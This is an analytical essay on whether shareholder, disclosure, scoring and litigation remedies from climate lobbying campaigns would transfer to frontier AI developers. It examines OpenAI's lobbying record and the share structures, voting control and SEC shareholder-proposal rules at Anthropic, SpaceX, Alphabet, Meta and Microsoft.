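# Why remedies for corporate climate lobbying may not transfer to privately held AI developers

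## The climate lobbying remedies and the argument against transferring them

Lobbying is communication meant to influence the decisions of legislators, regulators and other officials. Companies lobby directly, through their own staff and hired lobbyists, and indirectly, through trade associations and political groups that they or their executives fund. Much lobbying is routine, but companies draw criticism when they describe a danger in public and then work against rules that would reduce it. The difference between what a company says about a risk and what it lobbies for is called its say-do gap.

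The best-known gaps between what companies pledge and what they lobby for are in climate policy. Since about 2017, pension funds, asset managers and campaign groups have pressed large emitters to make their lobbying match their climate pledges. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same complaint. There are reasons to doubt that the methods used on emitters will work on these developers.

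ExxonMobil is a standard climate case. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2024) lists it among companies that made public statements about becoming greener while quietly lobbying against climate action. It also recounts a recording in which an ExxonMobil lobbyist described fighting climate science through "shadow groups" and targeting influential senators to weaken President Biden's climate proposals.

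The case of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is less clear-cut. In August 2024 OpenAI (2024) wrote to the California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose his bill, SB 1047. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*, the bill covered AI systems that cost more than $100 million to develop. It required developers to test for catastrophic risks before deployment and to be able to shut down a dangerous system. OpenAI wanted federal rules instead. Wiener replied, in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), that the company had not criticised any of the bill's provisions.

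By March 2025, Axios (2025) observed, the top AI companies had stopped begging for regulation and warning of dangers, and talked about growth and beating China. That August OpenAI (2025) warned California's governor of "a patchwork of state rules". The same month Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC network with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. (A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.)

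OpenAI then changed course in 2026. It first supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, but switched to a much stronger bill, SB 315, after employees objected, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI's federal blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, presents SB 315 and two other state laws as models for Congress. In September, Lehane asked for mandatory national safety requirements on OpenAI's behalf (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). These include independent assessment, incident reporting and alignment tests that a model must pass before deployment, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). Days later, the company's chief executive named two ways AI could go very badly and promised to slow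 down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026).

Whether OpenAI still has a say-do gap depends on whose lobbying counts. Brockman, its president, and his wife have given Leading the Future $25 million, and in 2025 the group and its affiliate, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law to override state AI laws. OpenAI says that Brockman gave in a personal capacity and that the company does not direct the group. The affiliate's director told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders, but Leading the Future's spokesman denied that OpenAI had ever funded it. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that the positions stop contradicting each other once one asks "who holds the pen". The gap seems to have narrowed a good deal since 2024 in OpenAI's official positions, but Brockman's political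 spending has changed less. Leading the Future recently endorsed New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, but it still backs candidates who oppose strict regulation.

### Six remedies and the test of transfer

A climate lobbying remedy is any method of bringing a company's lobbying into line with its stated climate position. A remedy works only when four conditions hold: someone has the standing to press the company, they can find out what it lobbies for, there is a standard for judging whether the lobbying is consistent with the stated position, and the company loses something it values if it ignores the demand. A remedy transfers to AI developers if these conditions also hold for them.

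Shareholder proposals and investor engagement depend on people who own shares. These investors need a record of the company's lobbying so they can judge it against the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. They talk to executives in private and, if that fails, put a resolution to the annual meeting. A company that refuses them risks an embarrassing vote, opposition to its directors and, as a last resort, investors selling their shares. Mishra (2024), in *Climate Lobbying*, gives "Review Public Policy Advocacy on Climate Change" as a typical title for such a resolution.

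In a trade association review, a company compares its policy positions with those of the industry groups it funds, publishes the comparison, and may leave a group that will not change its position. Investors usually request the review, and they need a list of the company's memberships and a record of what each group lobbies for. The standard for comparison is the company's own climate position or the Paris goal. A company that ignores a mismatch loses credibility with the investors who requested the review.

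Voluntary standards put investors' demands in writing. Climate Action 100+ (2025), the largest investor coalition on climate, has over 600 members who press 164 of the biggest corporate emitters, and its European lobbying group uses the Global Standard on Responsible Corporate Climate Lobbying. The standard, as described in ISS-Corporate's *Climate Lobbying*, asks companies to pledge support for the 1.5°C goal, oversee their lobbying, report on it annually and disclose what they pay trade associations. Companies report this information themselves and face no penalty for a breach unless shareholders act on it.

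Under independent scoring, an outside organization judges companies' lobbying. The think tank InfluenceMap gathers evidence of what companies and their associations tell governments and the public, and scores it against benchmarks from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. A bad score does some direct harm to a company's reputation and more through investors who use the scores, which InfluenceMap supplies for the coalition's own company benchmark.

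Governments, rather than investors, enforce disclosure laws. US companies must file complete quarterly reports on their federal lobbying, but, as Leippold and colleagues point out, they need not state whether they support or oppose a bill. The law penalizes a company for failing to file, but not for hypocritical lobbying that it reports accurately.

Investors, governments or injured people can sue a company. The Church of England Pensions Board, for example, joined a court case over corporate climate lobbying that Sustainable Investor's *Investors Take on Dark Arts of Lobbying* calls unprecedented. Plaintiffs need internal documents, which a court can force the company to produce, and must show that the company broke a legal duty, such as a duty not to mislead investors. A company that loses must pay damages or obey a court order.

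### What the remedies achieved on climate

Climate lobbying remedies appear to have worked best at securing disclosure. ISS-Corporate's *Shareholder Resolutions in Review* reports that investors withdrew most of their climate lobbying resolutions because companies agreed to disclose more. It puts average support for lobbying proposals of all kinds at 31.8%, so those that came to a vote usually lost. Support depended heavily on who held the shares. Sustainable Investor counted over 90% support for climate lobbying resolutions among eight European asset managers, against 27% at BlackRock and 11% at Dimensional.

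More companies are reporting on their climate lobbying, but few do so accurately. InfluenceMap's *Climate Action 100+ Target Companies and Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) found that a record 69 of 165 companies now act and report on mismatches with their industry associations. Only 1% published a detailed and accurate account of their climate lobbying, the same share as a year earlier. InfluenceMap's wider survey, *Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*, found that nearly three-quarters of companies reported something, but nearly 90% revealed little about their associations. An InfluenceMap analyst noted when Climate Action 100+ published its 2025 results that the quality of disclosure in North America had fallen by over 20% that year.

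Company positions moved too, though less evenly. The share of the coalition's target companies whose lobbying InfluenceMap rates as misaligned overall fell to 23% in 2024. InfluenceMap's *Climate Positive Investors Are Driving Progress on Corporate Policy Engagement* reports that the number of companies lobbying directly against the 1.5°C goal fell by 6% over the period it covers, and the number belonging to associations that did so fell by 14%. ESG Post's *Corporate climate lobbying in the EU becomes more science-aligned* reports that, among 200 companies in the EU, the aligned share rose from 3% in 2019 to 23% in 2025, while the misaligned share fell from 34% to 14%. But progress across the coalition's targets stalled in 2025, when only 2% met InfluenceMap's full criteria for aligned lobbying, down from 4%. North American oil and gas companies remained the worst performers throughout.

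These figures don't show that investors caused the change. The EU was passing many climate laws in the same years, and a company may stop fighting a rule because the rule has already passed. Showing that the remedies worked would require comparing these companies with similar ones that investors had not pressured.

Hastreiter (2026), in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, comes closest to supplying one. Climate Action 100+ picked its first 100 targets mechanically, as the largest listed emitters, so the choice could not favour companies that were already improving. It then added 61 more, such as Walmart and BMW, without publishing a clear criterion. Hastreiter compared both groups with other large emitters before and after the coalition approached its targets. He found no significant effect on climate disclosure or on carbon intensity (emissions per unit of output).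 He did find a significant effect on medium- and long-term emission targets, but none on short-term targets. The effect appeared mainly among the 61 companies that the coalition had picked by discretion, so selection may explain it. Coalition members held on average 4% of a target company's shares in 2017 and 19.5% by 2023, but larger stakes brought no significantly larger effect.

Hastreiter did not measure lobbying, and his disclosure measure covers climate reporting in general, so his results do not prove that engagement on lobbying failed. But they make it hard to accept the coalition's own success stories without question. A remedy may achieve little even when all four conditions favour it.

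The evidence is thinnest on whether these remedies affect policy. None of the evidence above ties a shareholder proposal, a review or a score to the fate of any particular law. There is good reason to think that lobbying itself does damage, however. Leippold and colleagues cite an estimate by Meng and Rode that lobbying cut the chance of passing the Waxman-Markey bill, a US cap-and-trade proposal that failed, by 13 percentage points, at an expected social cost of $60 billion.

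### The argument in four premises

The argument against transferring the climate remedies is that they did some good, but at companies that differ from AI developers.

1. Outside shareholders are missing. Frontier AI developers either have no shares on a public exchange or leave the deciding votes with insiders.
2. The risk comes from the core product. A supermarket can cut its emissions and go on selling groceries, which makes its climate harm a separable risk. An AI developer sells the very capability that it describes as dangerous.
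3. The harm lies ahead. Most of the damage that AI developers warn about has not happened yet.
4. The industry is concentrated. A handful of companies train the leading models, and each is rich enough to lobby in its own name.

Therefore remedies that worked on climate lobbying will mostly fail on AI developers.

Each premise threatens different remedies, and for a different reason.

| If this is true | It would disable | Because |
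|---|---|---|
| Outside shareholders are missing | Shareholder proposals and investor engagement, plus any voluntary standard or trade association review that relies on investors to demand it | Nobody outside has a vote to cast or a share to sell |
| The risk comes from the core product | Engagement, reviews and voluntary standards, so far as they aim to change positions and not just reporting | Giving way costs the company more than refusing |
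| The harm lies ahead | Lawsuits for damages, independent scoring, and voluntary standards that need a scientific benchmark | No injured party can sue, and experts have not agreed on what safe policy requires |
| The industry is concentrated | Trade association reviews and exits, and scoring that ranks a company against its peers | Companies can do without the association, and there are few peers |

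The table omits disclosure laws. A legal duty to report lobbying does not depend on who owns the company, what it sells, when the harm occurs or how many competitors it has. Disclosure laws could therefore transfer even if all the premises are true, which is why the conclusion needs the qualifier "mostly". The third premise also does not apply to lawsuits that do not claim damages for past injury, such as one alleging that a company misled its investors.

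The premise about shareholders is partly out of date, since SpaceX, the parent of the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, while OpenAI remains private. A listing exposes a company to market pressure as well as shareholder votes. Leippold and colleagues found that, since 2010, US companies that lobby more against climate policy have had to offer investors higher returns, by about 3% a year for each standard deviation of such lobbying. They interpret the higher returns as compensation for policy risk. Share prices also dipped when companies disclosed anti-climate lobbying, partly because climate-conscious institutions sold. A company without traded shares avoids that penalty. The shareholder tools may weaken even for listed companies. *Proxies for Politics* (Fisch and Robertson, 2025) notes that US regulators have already reformed the shareholder proposal process and may change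 it further, although proposals for disclosure of political activity have drawn consistent support.

The premise about the core product applies to oil companies as well as AI developers, but the climate record still lends it some support, because the remedies did worst in oil and gas. Leippold and colleagues found the same pattern within a single industry, electric utilities. Those that burn coal and gas do more of the lobbying against climate policy, and those that rely on nuclear power do more of the lobbying for it. If lobbying follows the business model this closely, ExxonMobil is the useful comparison for OpenAI or its rival Anthropic, and we can learn little about either from the encouraging averages across 164 companies.

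It is harder to judge from the climate record alone whether timing and concentration would stop the remedies from transferring. Much climate harm also lies ahead, yet InfluenceMap can score companies because the IPCC gives it a benchmark. The obstacle for AI may therefore be a lack of agreement about the harm more than a lack of damage so far. A small, concentrated industry could just as well be easier to watch.

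### What research says about borrowing from other campaigns

Researchers have compared AI companies with tobacco, drug and oil companies for some years, mostly to show that they behave alike. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) challenges readers to tell recent quotations about AI regulation from older ones by defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The similarity is real enough, but industries that lobby in the same way can still respond to different kinds of pressure.

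*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, published by Birhane, Angius and colleagues in June 2026, goes further and proposes lessons. Regulatory capture means that an industry has shaped the rules, or influenced the officials who enforce them, to its own benefit. The paper sorts the methods of capture into 27 mechanisms, from private meetings with regulators to retaliation against whistleblowers, and finds 249 instances in 100 news articles. These counts are uncertain because two people labelled each article and, before discussing their labels, had chosen identical mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 drawn systematically from Reuters. This bears directly on the information condition, because anyone who relied on ordinary news coverage to learn what AI companies lobby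 for would miss most of it.

Birhane and colleagues draw their remedies from earlier efforts against capture. They adopt the OECD's advice to consult a wider range of interests and make decisions more openly. They also borrow binding rules for contacts between officials and industry from tobacco control, along with protection of academic research from industry money. Where capture has already gone far, they recommend public campaigns, lawsuits, economic pressure and coalitions. They cite a review that found strong evidence that climate activism shifts public opinion and moderate evidence that it influences voting.

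Most of this advice is for governments and citizens, and none of it involves shareholder proposals. It is therefore largely unaffected by the premise about missing shareholders, but the study also leaves shareholder proposals, the main remedy for climate lobbying, untested. The study makes no causal claims and acknowledges that efforts to hold tobacco, drug and oil companies to account have often fallen short. It does not examine which conditions a tactic needed in its original setting, so its list is more useful as a set of candidates than as evidence that any of them will transfer to AI developers.

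*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that transparency was not enough in the case of tobacco, because companies could distort public understanding even when the evidence was available. Litigation did bring the necessary information to light, and it led to the largest redistribution of the costs of corporate wrongdoing in American legal history. But the plaintiffs were people whom smoking had already made ill and states that had already paid for their care, so a lawsuit on that model can be brought only after the injury has occurred.

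## What outside shareholders can do at each AI developer

The argument that these remedies may not transfer starts from the premise that AI developers are privately held. That was close to true at the beginning of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private. Since then, Anthropic has listed its shares and xAI has become part of a listed company, SpaceX. These changes weaken the premise less than it might seem, because "having public shareholders" covers four things that a company can grant separately.

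Anyone can buy traded shares, and holders who lose confidence can sell and push the price down. Outside shareholders can decide a vote only if they hold enough votes to outweigh the founders and executives who run the company. A shareholder with the right to put proposals on the ballot can raise a question, such as what the company lobbies for, in front of every other shareholder at the company's expense. A shareholder with the right to sue can claim for their own losses or bring a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

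Climate investors at a large American oil company had all four. Of the developers below, only Microsoft offers its shareholders the same set.

| Developer, December 2026 | Traded shares | Can outside votes outweigh insiders? | Proposals on the ballot | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | No. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors | No | Private investors only |
| Anthropic | Nasdaq, since November 2026 | No. The founders hold at least 50.1% | Yes, under a federal rule that the regulator wants to abolish | Yes, including over its public purpose |
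| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Nasdaq, since June 2026 | No. Elon Musk holds about 82% | Texas law sets high thresholds | Texas court or arbitration, and no class actions |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | Yes | No. The founders hold 52.9% | Yes, under the same federal rule | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No. The founder holds 60.8% | Yes, under the same federal rule | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the same federal rule | Yes |
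| Alibaba | New York and Hong Kong | Not for most board seats, which insiders fill by nomination | Not under US rules | Yes, for US securities claims |
| DeepSeek | None at the start of 2026 | No | No | No |

Microsoft trains its own models and is also a large investor in OpenAI. It has a single class of stock and no shareholder close to a majority, so shareholders could pass a resolution that management opposes. The Chinese developer Alibaba has traded in New York since 2014, but a partnership of its current and former managers nominates most of the board, and US rules on shareholder proposals exempt foreign companies like it. DeepSeek, also Chinese, grew out of a hedge fund and had no significant outside shareholders at the start of the year.

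OpenAI is still private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, decided against listing in 2026. For now, any pressure from its owners must come through private investors or the foundation.

### Anthropic: public stock and a permanent minority

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the public had bought 1.127 billion of them at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion in total, nearly all from the company itself. Buyers received Class A stock, which carries one vote a share, but the company's four other classes of stock leave that vote with little influence.

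The most important class is Class F, a single share held by a company that the seven co-founders own together. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that share always carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally. It pays no dividends and has no claim on the company's assets. Founders who keep control through ordinary supervoting stock lose some of it whenever they sell or give away shares. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they could part with 98% and still control the vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Issuing more stock would not dilute their control either, because all the Class A shares together carry 49.9% however many there are. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be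 able to affect the outcome of any matter".

A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that the trust elects four directors and the general vote elects three. The founders' share decides those three, so public shareholders elect no directors.

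Some of Anthropic's largest outside owners hold Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as Class A but votes only where the law requires it. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought $26 billion of Class N alongside the public offering. Zinner puts Amazon's total stake at 14.6% of the company and Google's at 13.4%, all in Class N. A climate campaign would have tried to win over these two holders first because together they own 28% of the stock, but at Anthropic their support would add no votes. If Amazon sold its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would convert to Class A, but Class A holders would still have 49.9% of the vote between them, split among more people.

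The founders' majority is larger than 50.1%, because each of them also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total. Excluding the non-voting stock held by Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund leaves at most about 11 billion Class A shares. The founders' combined 1.7 billion would then be about 15% of the class and add about 7 points to their share of the vote. On this rough estimate, they hold about 57% of the general vote and everyone else holds about 43%.

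Outside votes would count in two situations. First, if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40 and the proposal passes. Second, the Class F share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days. Public shareholders could then win advisory votes and elect three directors, but the trust would still elect four.

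Neither situation looks close. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees hold Class E stock, which votes on a few limited matters. The people to persuade are therefore Anthropic's founders and trustees. The trustees would have the same powers had Anthropic stayed private.

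When Anthropic listed its shares, outside shareholders kept more of their right to sue than of their right to vote. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law lets shareholders sue to enforce that balance if they own 2% of the company or, where the company is listed, $2 million of its stock, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so a modest pension fund or charitable foundation can meet the threshold.

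Such a fund could argue that lobbying against a safety law neglected the company's stated purpose, but it would probably lose. Delaware law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment could have approved it, and directors whose minutes record a discussion of the public interest would be hard to fault. Still, the claim would directly concern the gap between what the company says and what it does, and oil companies with ordinary charters never faced a comparable claim.

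Listing also gave outsiders a statement of risk with legal consequences, since buyers of the shares can sue over a materially misleading prospectus. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's filing plays down the danger of its technology and its own willingness to pay for safety. Outsiders can now compare what the company tells legislators with what it tells investors in a document for which it is liable.

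### SpaceX: one controlling shareholder and few ways to sue

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, so an investor who wants to question xAI's lobbying must buy SpaceX shares. Those shares have one vote each, while Class B shares have ten. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, puts Musk's share of the votes after the offering at about 82.4%, nearly all of it from Class B. National Law Review (2026) gives 85.1% and notes that the arrangement has no expiry date. Either percentage would let Musk decide every shareholder vote.

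Class B holders also elect a majority of the directors separately, and only they can vote Musk out as chief executive or chairman. He holds most of Class B, so they cannot remove him without his consent. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large asset owners, wrote to the company before the listing to object that buyers would have "little or no voice" (CII, 2026). Anthropic has two checks that SpaceX lacks. Its arrangement depends on seven people agreeing, and a separate trust fills most of its board.

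Both are controlled companies, meaning one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq excuses controlled companies from some of its governance rules, such as the requirement that most directors be independent. SpaceX told investors it intended to use such exemptions.

SpaceX also restricts lawsuits far more tightly. Small investors usually sue a listed company through a class action, which pools claims that would cost too much to pursue individually. SpaceX's bylaws send disputes to the Texas Business Court, require arbitration where that court is unavailable, and bar class actions in either case. They also prevent investors from consolidating separate cases and waive jury trials, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026). It ranks the terms among the most comprehensive adopted by any major newly listed company. SpaceX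 warned that they might discourage lawsuits against the company and its directors.

Anyone trying to show that a company's actions contradict its statements mainly loses access to documents when a dispute goes to arbitration instead of court. A suit alleging that a company misled investors about its policy positions depends on internal records, which courts can compel the company to hand over. Arbitrators generally order much less disclosure, and their proceedings are usually private.

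Derivative suits remain possible in theory, but a shareholder must own 3% of SpaceX to bring one. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* puts that stake at roughly $37 billion, based on the company's own valuation of $1.25 trillion. Because the threshold is a percentage, the cost of meeting it rises with the share price. Anthropic's threshold is $2 million, though it applies to a different and narrower kind of suit. SpaceX shareholders therefore need a stake worth about 18,000 times as much as Anthropic shareholders do before a judge will consider whether the directors did their duty.

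### What a founder majority does to a vote

Suppose insiders hold a fraction *f* of the votes and oppose a proposal, and a fraction *s* of the remaining votes support it. If everyone votes, total support is

(1 − *f*) × *s*

Even if every outsider votes in favour (*s* = 1), support is only 1 − *f*. When *f* is 50.1%, the proposal gets 49.9% and fails. At SpaceX, the maximum support is 17.6%.

Dividing a reported result by 1 − *f* reverses the formula and estimates support among outside shareholders, provided that the insiders all voted no. The headline results at Alphabet and Meta make outside support look much weaker than it is. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reports the results of both companies' 2026 annual meetings and the founders' voting power at the time. The last column below applies this calculation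 to those results.

| Proposal in 2026 | Company | Reported support | Estimated support among outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every share one vote | Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% |
| Give every share one vote | Meta | 26.5% | 68% |
| Report on risks from the data used to train AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| Report on risks from the data used to train AI | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Report on how AI and data centres affect climate targets | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
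| Report on how AI and data centres affect climate targets | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

These estimates are more likely too low than too high, because founders nearly always vote and some outsiders don't, which makes the founders' block a larger share of the votes cast. If only 85% of outside votes at Alphabet were cast, about 72% of those votes supported equal voting, rather than 66%. Amazon provides a rough check on the method because its founder does not control the company and its shareholders voted on the same data-centre proposal as Alphabet's and Meta's. The proposal received 18.4% at Amazon, close to the 16% and 18% that the formula gives for outsiders at the other two.

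Founders clearly defeated the proposal for equal voting against the wishes of most other shareholders. Glass Lewis also concludes that most independent shareholders at both companies wanted it. The proposal would have passed under equal voting. Founders own less than 20% of each company's economic value, so two-thirds support among the other shareholders comes to at least 53% of the total.

The AI proposals, by contrast, would have lost by a wide margin even if the founders had not voted. The most popular won support from about a quarter of outside shareholders. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta has also fallen, from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Some of that decline reflects which proposals reached the ballot. For example, a 2026 proposal for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon got 0.001%. The training-data proposal came back in nearly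 the same form, and its support barely changed at Alphabet or Meta. Glass Lewis infers that investors are reluctant to override a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible fix.

Most outside shareholders at these three companies have not wanted to press them on AI, perhaps because the product that worries campaigners also earns the returns. So founder control is not what has defeated shareholder proposals on AI so far. The premise about missing shareholders, by contrast, assumes that outsiders would press AI developers if they had the votes.

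However, none of the AI proposals that Glass Lewis describes asked about lobbying, a subject that has drawn more support from shareholders. Lobbying proposals of all kinds averaged 31.8% support in the ISS-Corporate figures given earlier, and some on climate won a majority. In May 2020 the asset manager BNP Paribas asked Chevron to report on whether its lobbying matched the Paris Agreement, and 53% of votes cast supported the request. Chevron has one class of stock and no controlling shareholder, so outside shareholders had enough votes to pass the proposal.

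If outside shareholders at the AI developers supported the same proposal at the same rate as Chevron's did, it would get about 26% of the vote at Anthropic, 25% at Alphabet, 21% at Meta and 9% at SpaceX. It would pass only at Microsoft. The 9% at SpaceX would mean that most shareholders other than Musk had voted yes, though a journalist would very likely report it as a heavy defeat.

Shareholder proposals like the one at Chevron are advisory, so the board could have ignored the majority vote. Chevron published a report on its climate lobbying later that year, but North American oil and gas companies remained InfluenceMap's worst performers. The vote led to disclosure but, as far as anyone can tell, not much change in position. If founders hold a majority of the votes at an AI developer, then, outside shareholders mainly lose a way to press for disclosure.

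### Getting a proposal onto the ballot

Chevron's shareholders could vote on lobbying because of Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The rule requires a US listed company to print an eligible shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement, the document sent to every shareholder before the annual meeting. Without the rule, someone who wanted a vote would have to contact the other shareholders at their own expense. To be eligible, a shareholder needs only $2,000 of stock held for three years, $15,000 held for two, or $25,000 held for one.

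Even the shortest of those periods delays any campaign at the newly listed developers. Someone who bought SpaceX stock at the listing cannot qualify before June 2027. A buyer in Anthropic's offering must wait until November 2027, so their first chance is probably the 2028 annual meeting.

A company may exclude a shareholder proposal on any of thirteen grounds, such as that it concerns ordinary business operations. For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal explained its reasons to SEC staff, the shareholder could reply, and the staff wrote back to say whether they agreed. Their view was not binding, but most companies followed it.

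The SEC has dismantled this system in stages. Keel, May and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, trace the steps:

- On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop judging most exclusions for the 2026 season, citing the backlog from a government shutdown. A company that declared it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal could still get a letter of no objection, which the staff issued without checking the claim.
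- On 14 August 2026 the staff stopped sending those letters too, and stopped ruling on whether a proposal was improper under state law, the one question they had kept.

A company that plans to exclude a shareholder's proposal must still notify the SEC and the shareholder, and explain why, at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement. A shareholder who disagrees now has to go to court, as six did in 2026. Keel and colleagues, who are corporate lawyers, think the August step changed little because the letters it ended had no substance anyway.

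The larger change was the loss of staff review in November 2025, and Amazon's record suggests that it mattered. In 2025, Amazon gave notice that it would exclude twelve proposals. Staff agreed on five, shareholders withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026, without staff review, Amazon gave notice on seven, and none reached the ballot. Alphabet tried to exclude only one proposal in 2026, and Meta none, plausibly because companies whose founders can outvote everyone else have less reason to keep proposals off the ballot. If so, the loss of staff review hurts outside shareholders most at companies where they might win a vote.

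In *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, which seeks to save the rule, Lewis, Rothstein and colleagues report that AI proposals did badly without staff review because neither side had earlier guidance on AI to cite. They also report that companies obtained no-objection letters for excluding proposals on political spending, although staff had consistently refused to support exclusion on that subject. A proposal about an AI developer's lobbying would concern both AI and political spending. The petitioners include investors who file such proposals, so they have an interest in describing the season as a bad one. They concede that some companies printed proposals they could have excluded because they feared being sued.

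On 16 September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed to abolish the rule, arguing in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that it never had the statutory authority to adopt it. State law and each company's own documents would then decide whether shareholders can make proposals at all. The SEC invited comments for 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. Rule 14a-8 remains in force unless the SEC adopts the rescission.

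A shareholder who cannot get a proposal into the proxy statement may still be able to raise it at the meeting, but a companion change would weaken this fallback. Most shareholders don't attend and instead authorize the company to vote on their behalf. The SEC wants to give companies more freedom to cast those votes as they choose on proposals raised at the meeting, although shareholders could tick a box to withhold that power over their own shares.

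SpaceX shows what state rules might look like if they replaced the federal one. Under a 2025 Texas statute, a listed company may require anyone making a proposal to own $1 million of its stock or 3% of its voting shares, to have held it for six months, and to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. SpaceX has opted in. The $1 million minimum is 40 times the highest federal one, which rules out most individuals and small charities but not a pension fund. Taken literally, the solicitation rule would let a shareholder comply by sending the proposal to Musk alone, even though contacting every other investor would fall far short of 67%.

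It is unclear whether Texas law can keep a proposal off the ballot when the federal rule, Rule 14a-8, would put it on. Abolishing Rule 14a-8 would remove the conflict and leave the Texas thresholds in force. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, which has no comparable statute, so its shareholders would depend on the company's bylaws. Microsoft's shareholders would lose the most from abolition, because Microsoft is the only developer in the table where a proposal on AI lobbying could win.

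### Whether a losing vote can still move a board

Defenders of shareholder proposals reply that proposals are advisory even when they pass, so they have always worked by persuasion, and a large minority can also persuade a board. Lewis and colleagues cite the SEC's view in 2022 that years of investor support had helped to establish practices that are now common, such as annual elections for directors. The climate record partly supports this argument, since most climate lobbying resolutions ended in a deal on disclosure and never came to a vote.

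The reply is right about the formal position, but it leaves out why boards listen. Directors at a widely held company who ignore a 40% vote may face the same shareholders at the next election. Directors at Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta face no such risk, because the founders or the trust will re-elect them. At those companies, a large vote can work only through embarrassment or by convincing a founder.

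Shareholders have proposed equal voting rights at Alphabet and Meta year after year. About two-thirds of outside shareholders now support the proposal, but both companies have kept their share structures. Because the proposal asks founders to give up control of their companies, their refusal doesn't show that they would also refuse a request that asked less of them.

Meta may soon show more clearly how it responds to outside shareholders. In 2026, most of them voted for an annual vote on executive pay instead of one every three years, and nearly half supported publishing vote results separately for each class of share. Granting both requests would require the founder to give up almost nothing. Publishing results by share class would also make losing votes more useful, because everyone could see how outside shareholders voted without having to estimate it. If Meta refuses even these requests,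 a minority vote on its lobbying would probably not get a better response.

The signs on AI are discouraging so far. Shareholders refiled the training-data proposal at Alphabet and Meta in 2026 after it lost in 2025, and did the same with the data-centre proposal at Amazon. Shareholders rarely refile a request once a company has satisfied them, so those boards had presumably not done enough, possibly because support of 10% or 20% is too low to embarrass them.

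In Hastreiter's study, larger stakes did not significantly increase Climate Action 100+'s effect, even though the initiative's targets were mostly companies where outside votes could win. If voting power made little measurable difference there, the lack of it at Anthropic or SpaceX may limit outside shareholders' influence less than campaigners suppose.

Outside shareholders' remaining option is to threaten to sell, which requires traded shares but no voting rights. The threat works only if the company cares about its share price, and Anthropic has reason to. Zinner reports that it has roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The public offering and accompanying private sale raised about $117 billion in total after fees, so unless its revenue grows very fast, the company will need to raise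 money from investors again, and a lower share price would make that more expensive.

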